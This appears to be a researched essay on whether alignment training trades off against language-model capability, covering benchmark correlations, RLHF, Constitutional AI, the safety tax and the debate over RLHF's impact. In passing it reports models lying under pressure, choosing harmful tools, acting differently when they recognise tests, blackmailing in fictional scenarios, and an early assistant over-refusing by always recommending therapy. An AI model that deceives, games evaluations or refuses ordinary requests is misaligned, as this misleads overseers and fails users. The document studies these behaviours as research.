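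3. **Extract one capability score.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. If all 12 benchmarks had the same weight, each weight would be 0.289, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 12 × 0.289 ≈ 3.5. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single number captured 71% of the variation in the table.
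4. **Compare it with safety.** They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With five models, if only the top two swap places, it is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by calculating how strongly the capability benchmarks correlated with one another. The average was 0.68, and they treated anything below 0.40 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

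| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
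| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test knowledge or general quality. A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what people consider wrong, even if it would do those things itself. MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how models behave, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behavior but warn against relying on it without measuring.

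Small differences in how a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Across language models, one measure of calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.20, while another, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better.

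Ren and colleagues consider safety benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability hard to misuse, because larger models do worse on them and so can't use them to pass as safer. But WMDP's correlation of −0.88 is stronger than one of 0.79. WMDP asks questions about dangerous subjects, and the ability to answer them rises with general ability. By this measure, dangerous knowledge was among the safety properties least separable from capability, at least when nobody had tried to remove it.

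### What correlations across models cannot show

Ren and colleagues compared finished models from different developers. They did not change one part of a model's training and observe the effect, so their coefficients cannot show that capability causes safety or harms it. If large companies spend more on both pretraining and safety training, their models will score higher on both capability and safety, even if neither kind of training affects the other.

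For the same reason, a correlation between alignment and capability cannot measure the alignment tax. One company might lose some capability by aligning its model but make up for it with a larger budget, so that the model scores as well as a rival's unaligned model. The scores would then show no trade-off, even though there was one. Alignment could also leave capability unchanged but still correlate with it because only well-funded developers worked on alignment.

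The sample was also small. With 26 models, a true correlation anywhere between about 0 and 0.7 could easily produce a measured value of 0.40. Eight of the models belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5, so the 26 were not independent. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero too. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the coefficients are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

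### Newer tests of the same question

Later studies have tried to measure conduct separately from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) prompts a model in a way that pressures it to lie, then asks about the same claim without the pressure to find out what it believes. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

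*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model would do from what it can do by giving it two simulated tools for the same job. The safe tool keeps returning errors, and the harmful one comes with an explicit warning. Since the model only has to choose, its choice depends little on skill. In the results, the tendency to choose the harmful tool was largely unrelated to general capability, but it was sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 16% of the time, and 59% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warning.

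Other results suggest a closer link between alignment and capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and accepting correction. Models that did well on one kind usually did well on the others, and a single factor captured 60% of the variation. For the 19 models also scored on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, this alignment factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit the pattern. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over long tasks, models better at following instructions were also generally safer.

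A single alignment factor is hard to reconcile with *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which re-examined nine of Ren and colleagues' safety benchmarks that did not track capability. Many of them barely correlated with each other either, apart from the three jailbreak tests. The results may differ because Petrova and Burden used scenarios in a similar format and had one model judge them all, whereas the older benchmarks had little in common. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may train many good behaviours at once, which would produce a common factor even if the behaviours had no deeper connection.

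The measured relationship between capability and safety also depends on which models are compared. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two tests of knowledge into a capability score. The score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a strong correlation among a handful of models can easily be due to chance.

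Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on their developer. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Something developers do, other than making a model more or less capable, therefore seems to affect its safety. It could be their choice of pretraining data, their post-training or both, but the comparison cannot distinguish these.

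Capability can also distort measurements of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and may behave differently in real use. If a more capable model gets a better safety score, it may be better aligned, or it may be better at recognising the test.

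## Alignment techniques that also raise capability

Testing the same model before and after applying an alignment technique shows the technique's effect more clearly than comparing finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the earliest large before-and-after tests between 2021 and 2023. Some models scored higher afterward and others lower, and the same model could improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

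### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, mostly on prompts that customers had submitted. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Accounts of this finding differ on which version of GPT-3 the small model beat. Ouyang and colleagues scored every model by how often raters preferred its answers to those of a single baseline, a full-size GPT-3 fine-tuned on example answers written by contractors. The small model scored higher than both plain GPT-3 and GPT-3 with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, but the researchers did not claim that it beat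 the fine-tuned baseline.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a prompt 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%).

On public benchmarks, however, RLHF made the model worse at several tasks GPT-3 could already do. The scores below are for the largest models, which were given a few solved examples in the prompt.

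| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Reasoning about the contents of a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| WMT 2015 | Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | Judging whether a conclusion follows from a text | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

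The last column shows the remedy. While reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that people liked, Ouyang and colleagues kept training it to predict ordinary pretraining text as well, by adding this term to the quantity they maximised:

γ × average of ln p(pretraining text)

The constant γ sets how much the old task counts. Mixing in the old data recovered most of the lost performance and made little difference to the raters' preferences. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. In tests on the smallest model, even 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores.

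Without examples in the prompt, the recovery was much less complete. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP in that setting, while InstructGPT scored only 15.2, even with pretraining text mixed into its training. A few examples show a model what form of answer the test requires, so much of the remaining loss probably came from how InstructGPT answered rather than from a loss of ability.

Reinforcement learning for the largest model also took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it helped more with their customers' tasks than making the model 100 times larger.

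### Small models lost and large models gained

Anthropic had begun with a simpler method than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a prompt of about 4,600 words in front of each request. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

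On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, apparently because it confused them, but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly at every size. Formatting the Lambada questions differently changed the scores much more than the prompt did, so a small drop on a benchmark like this is hard to interpret.

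The following year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They averaged accuracy over benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models did markedly worse after RLHF. The two largest did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained some. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

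Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the training data may have favoured large models over small ones, because almost all the human comparisons came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters. They also warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

RLHF even improved coding, although the human feedback contained almost no code. The largest model solved more problems on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, after RLHF than before. But the gain was modest, and Bai and colleagues got slightly better results by giving the original code model a good prompt.

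### Constitutional AI

As a side effect of RLHF for harmlessness, an early version of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This was partly because crowd workers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour marked the *more* harmful of two answers. The model learned what to avoid but got few examples of a good reply to a difficult question, and it could score well just by refusing.

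In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements about harm with the model's own. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it in two stages.

1. **Critique and revise.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, usually badly. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer under one of the principles and write a better one. After several rounds, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.
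2. **Compare and reinforce.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a preference model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, so the method replaced only half of the human labels. Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained with ordinary RLHF. Their instructions were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suited a method designed to reduce evasiveness.

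This is evidence that helping and avoiding harm conflict less, not that the model is better at mathematics or code. There is clearer evidence that capability helps alignment. On 438 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models were better at choosing the right answer, and step-by-step reasoning improved the large ones further. A more capable model can therefore supervise this kind of training better.

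### Confidence after post-training

Post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam results. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Post-training did greatly improve GPT-4's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions.

But post-training made the model's confidence a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI reports that the base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". This matters to anyone who relies on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. For example, if 1,000 answers each have a stated confidence of 90%, a user will expect about 100 mistakes, but there will be 250 if only 75% of the answers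 are right.

Calibration does not fit neatly under either alignment or capability. Askell and colleagues listed it as part of honesty, one of their three criteria for an aligned assistant. By that definition, GPT-4's post-training improved some parts of its alignment but made its calibration worse.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated when it stated its confidence in words than when researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to its answers, so the model still had some information about how likely its answers were to be correct. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

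Further training can restore some of a model's lost calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, a small model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem. The loss of calibration therefore seems to come from what developers reward, which they could change.

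### What safety training costs now

In recent tests on small open models, safety fine-tuning caused little loss of performance on most benchmarks. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) applied a new method of safety fine-tuning to four finished models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Range of changes on four other benchmarks | Average of those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +9.1 | −2.3 to 0.0 | −1.4 |
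| Llama 3 8B | +14.3 | −3.7 to +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13.8 | −3.2 to +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +11.8 | −1.2 to +0.7 | −0.3 |

All figures are in percentage points. Across the four models, scores on the other benchmarks fell by an average of about 0.6 points. However, these benchmarks cover science questions, common sense and general knowledge, and do not require long chains of reasoning.

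Researchers have found the largest losses in reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question led to the same short piece of reasoning and then a refusal. SafeChain contained long reasoning written for each question. The paper then measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

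| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight GPUs. It eliminated nearly all the harmful answers, but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points and left the model almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer as it had been before the reasoning training.

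Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results on two other models are less uniform. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on the science test by only 1 point, while its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. LIMO-32B's score dropped 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO-32B lost capability without becoming safer, its result looks more like a poor match between the data and the model than a trade-off between capability and safety.

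SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model, so it probably resembled what the DeepSeek model being trained would have written. Huang and colleagues suggested that this explained the small loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to match the target model's writing style. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, while keeping the model as safe. The model lost more of its reasoning ability when the examples were further from its usual output.

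Much of the alignment tax may thus be ordinary forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats it as the loss of old skills when training moves to a new task. Fine-tuning unrelated to safety can also cause this loss. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning for mathematics lowered a model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning for mathematics left those scores essentially unchanged.

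*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. Measured effects range from a 31-point loss to almost none, which does not support "inevitably". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Safety training also doesn't have to come last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding examples of good conduct during pretraining had only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities.

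### Reasoning about the rules

A model that can reason about mathematics can also reason about whether to answer a request. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced in late 2024, trains models to do so. The model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy and works out how the policy applies before it answers. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results. Developers then train the model on the highest-graded examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to recall the rules and apply them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy.

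Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 became harder to trick and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model that only learns to refuse more often usually becomes harder to trick but refuses more harmless requests. Avoiding needless refusals makes a model more useful, but not better at solving problems. As in Constitutional AI, greater capability made the safety training work better.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes a related method designed to avoid the safety tax. The method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training requests of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

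Reasoning ability alone does not make a model safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, came from OpenAI, whose safety training may explain the result as well as reasoning does. Together, these findings probably mean that reasoning helps when developers have trained a model to apply it to safety. Even then, a model can behave unsafely, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the underlying base model.

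### Three explanations of the gains

When an alignment technique raises a model's scores, there are at least three possible reasons. The training may specify the task better, so that the model answers the question instead of continuing the text in some other way. It may draw out an ability that the model already has but uses unreliably, or it may create a new ability.

A developer who only needs to specify the task could write a better prompt instead of training the model. But if the training creates new ability, an alignment technique can also add new hazards.

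Two experiments help tell the explanations apart. In one, the base model gets a clear prompt with good examples. In the other, it tries each question many times, and a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Source of the gain | Base model with a good prompt | Base model with a good prompt and many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Better specification | Catches up | Catches up |
| Drawing out existing ability | Stays behind | Catches up |
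| New ability | Stays behind | Stays behind |

A short prompt closed about half of the gap in human preference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time. Under the formula that reward models use to convert a lead in score into a win rate, these figures correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points. The prompt won a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, so a longer search might have closed more of the gap.

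Anthropic's results also suggest that alignment techniques bring out abilities a model already has. Askell and colleagues improved their large models' coding with a prompt, which changes no parameters and so cannot have created a lasting ability. The benchmark gains from RLHF in 2022 disappeared when both the RLHF model and the base model were given examples of the task. A prompted base model also matched or beat the RLHF model at coding.

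The match between the training and the task matters too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with written instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. InstructGPT had been trained on the kinds of requests customers made. Only about 18% of those requests were for easily scored tasks such as classification and short questions, which made up most of FLAN and T0.

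The second experiment, with many attempts, usually measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training raises the chance on one try to 60%, the trained model looks 30 times better on a single attempt, even though the base model could usually solve the problem within 100.

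Most experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers rather than good conduct, but the training method is similar. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several model families before and after such training. Training made the models more reliable, so they did better when given few attempts at a problem. It also narrowed what they could do. When given many attempts, the base models could find every reasoning path that the trained models used, and could also solve some problems that the trained models no longer solved.

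More recent work has found exceptions:

- **Help from a teacher.** *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the edge of their ability, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what they had learned. Their scores rose on the first attempt and also at 256 attempts.
- **Earlier training.** *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models. Their scores on grade-school mathematics rose both at one attempt and at 32.
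- **Agents.** *KARL* (2026) trained an agent whose score with two attempts was higher than the base model's with 16. The agent also solved some problems on which the base model had failed all 16 times.

The first result is the easiest to explain. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A teacher supplies the missing step. The evidence from agents is weaker than it looks, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average will still fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

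Scoring a model on whether any of its many attempts is correct can overstate its ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating such scores as a perfect measure of ability for this reason. It also describes evidence that changing the pretraining data changes which behaviours reinforcement learning later amplifies. The same post-training can therefore have different results in models pretrained on different data, at least for reasoning.

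*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either make existing behaviour more likely or extend what a model can do, depending on where the training signal and the candidate answers come from.

For RLHF, the evidence mostly suggests that capability gains come from better specification and from drawing out abilities the model already had. Bai and colleagues noticed that reward rose during training much as it would have if they had picked the best of several answers from the original model, a method that adds no new ability. The RLHF model's lead over the base model on HumanEval fits this explanation less well, because it persisted even when both models had 100 attempts per problem. But the base model lacked the special prompt in that comparison, so better specification could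 still account for the lead.

### The helpful part and the harmless part

Alignment training teaches a model to help the user and avoid harm. Most of the capability gain may come from learning to help, as with GPT-4.

InstructGPT's success came almost entirely from training to be helpful. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. The model became better at following bad instructions as well as good ones. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the largest InstructGPT's text scored 0.20 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for biased language, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

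Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two goals conflicted. Preference models that Bai and colleagues trained on only one goal did much worse than chance at picking the better answer by the other. Larger models learned both better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model but by only 1.5% in the largest. An assistant trained on both kinds of data was still very helpful and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone.

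Harmlessness training on its own has a worse record of raising capability. It led to the therapy recommendations in Anthropic's early assistant and the large capability losses in Huang and colleagues' reasoning models. The clearest gain from recent safety training is on TruthfulQA, which tests honesty more than refusal of harmful requests.

Researchers can isolate the effect of refusal on capability by removing refusal from a finished model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this with four strong open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal representations largely controls refusal. Adjusting the parameters so that the model can no longer use this direction removes the refusals and leaves most of its abilities intact. Both versions retain the helpful part of the training, so comparing them gives an estimate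 of how much safety reduces capability.

RLHF's gains give every developer a reason to teach models to follow instructions, but much less reason to teach them when not to follow them, because a developer can train for helpfulness alone.

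## Whether alignment research can be told apart from capability research

Many of the people who developed RLHF for language models, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's laboratory DeepMind, took it up as safety work. It then became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Some people who worry about AI conclude that researchers should choose projects that make models safer without making them more capable. Others accept the overlap because companies adopt safety methods that also improve their products. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) and thinks it barely sped up AI development. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the distinction between alignment research and capability research has lost most of its meaning.

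### Measuring the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) observe that a more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage. A project that raises both a safety score and general ability may therefore leave people better or worse off. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the gain in general ability a "capabilities externality" and advise safety researchers to keep it small.

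They ask researchers to take two measurements. One is how much a method improves some measure of safety. The other is how much it changes scores that track general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those in its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a new method deserves credit only for what it adds beyond the usual trend:

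credit = gain in safety − b × gain in general ability

Here b is the gain in safety that ordinarily comes with a one-point gain in general ability. If b is 0.5, a method that raises accuracy by 8 points and anomaly detection by 4 scores 0, because 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. A method that raises detection by 4 points without changing accuracy scores 4. Hendrycks and Mazeika's plots for real classifiers show that detection can improve with little change in accuracy, so at least some safety work passes their test.

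Research on language models is harder to classify as alignment or capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others because it is plainly a capability, and they are wary of training on user preferences because users prefer smarter models.

Some researchers object that certain safety problems appear only in very capable models, so somebody concerned with safety has to build such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that capability research already has enough people, so safety researchers can wait for others to build the models and work on the many neglected problems in the meantime.

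A more serious difficulty is that the two measurements describe a model, while the worry is about the pace of the whole field. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several public benchmarks, and post-training left GPT-4's exam results almost unchanged. By those results, RLHF would have counted as safety work with few side effects, yet it helped turn language models into products, which attract investment. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognized the problem with RLHF by thinking about what users want, and a benchmark of general ability would not have revealed it.

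Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check), raised a scientific objection in the comments under Ngo's essay. Marks argued that people who study alignment keep running into questions about capability, and vice versa. Researchers who avoid those questions, or investigate them in secret, find it harder to do good science.

### Safety methods that pay

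In Anthropic's first paper, Askell and colleagues gave the company's own reason for combining the two kinds of work. In a passage that Ngo quotes, they wrote that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". They argued that researchers used to have an excuse, because no general and highly capable AI existed to work on, but that large language models had removed it. Anthropic would therefore build an assistant and try to align it.

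That justifies working on capable models. Marks goes further and thinks it basically inevitable that progress in alignment will speed up sales, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, when an agent ignores an instruction and deletes a customer's files, safety researchers worry and the company loses the customer. Another of Ngo's readers pointed out that a company cannot release a model it cannot get to behave, and then has less money for the next one.

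This overlap helps safety methods spread, but it also weakens the case for safety researchers to develop them. A reader who posts as Raemon argued that companies already have commercial reasons to fix the faults they can see. If safety researchers fix those faults sooner, the next model also arrives sooner, and nobody gains time. Raemon thought they would do more good by working on problems that are hard to see and that no customer pays to solve. Another reader replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix, but not obvious enough for governments to halt development until it is fixed. Still, Raemon's point seems right about much of RLHF. Companies adopt what pays, so it makes sense to make safety methods cheap, as Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend. But that doesn't justify people worried about AI doing profitable work that others would do anyway.

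Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, later moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. He has written that safety work inside AI labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for accepting this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

Christiano sees RLHF as a first step. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a model is to train it towards actions that people, perhaps with help from AI, rate highly. He expects this to run into trouble when people cannot judge what a model does, but researchers who want to solve that problem need a working version of the simple method. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He also doubts that anyone would have listened to warnings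 about the limits of RLHF before somebody had built it.

He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He estimates that his work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days. He says that others would have adopted RLHF once they needed it, and that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well.

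Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought other factors mattered more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, it was easy to try, and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

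The two then estimated how much sooner the money might bring AGI. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. He also worried that more companies would join the race, which would make AI harder to regulate.

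The evidence about RLHF was poor. OpenAI had recently released two similar models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the pretraining data. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, was apparently trained without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that companies could not sell a chatbot without RLHF. Another reader replied that Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself more than other models that lacked RLHF.

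Ngo later sided with Habryka and cited InstructGPT, but he overstated its result. He wrote that people preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger that had been fine-tuned on examples, which would be strong evidence that examples are a poor substitute for RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues claimed a win only over versions of GPT-3 without that fine-tuning. When a reader raised a different problem with the comparison, Ngo accepted that the advantage might be much smaller than it looked. He still criticised Christiano for leaving the method's most striking published result out of a defence of RLHF.

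Another commenter argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner" matters in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but timing affects the harm as well as the benefits. If his work gave safety researchers a year's head start in studying RLHF, it may have given product teams a year's head start too.

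### Ngo's history of the field

Ngo's essay was online by late August 2026 and drew dozens of replies. It describes how the same thing happened at three companies.

- **OpenAI.** Around 2018 safety researchers had several theoretical proposals for supervising AI more capable than people. The engineering they did was on RLHF, which led to InstructGPT. Ngo finds very little in it that a far-sighted developer interested only in capability would have done differently. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the scaling up of GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Some safety researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet, because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
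- **DeepMind.** Irving arrived from OpenAI and in 2020 helped to start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the paper about it presented the work as improving alignment. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."
- **Anthropic.** Its researchers did not set out to make existing assistants helpful, honest and harmless. They built an assistant so that they would have something to align. Ngo thinks that "helpful" merged alignment with capability, and that "harmless" came to mean protecting the brand and restricting political speech.

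Ngo blames a habit of justifying projects by their marginal impact, the difference one person's work makes if everything else stays the same. Nobody can check such an estimate, so people who want to do exciting, well-paid work can usually find one that supports it. A common excuse was that somebody else would build the system anyway, when that person was most likely a safety researcher at another company using the same excuse. Ngo compares this to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

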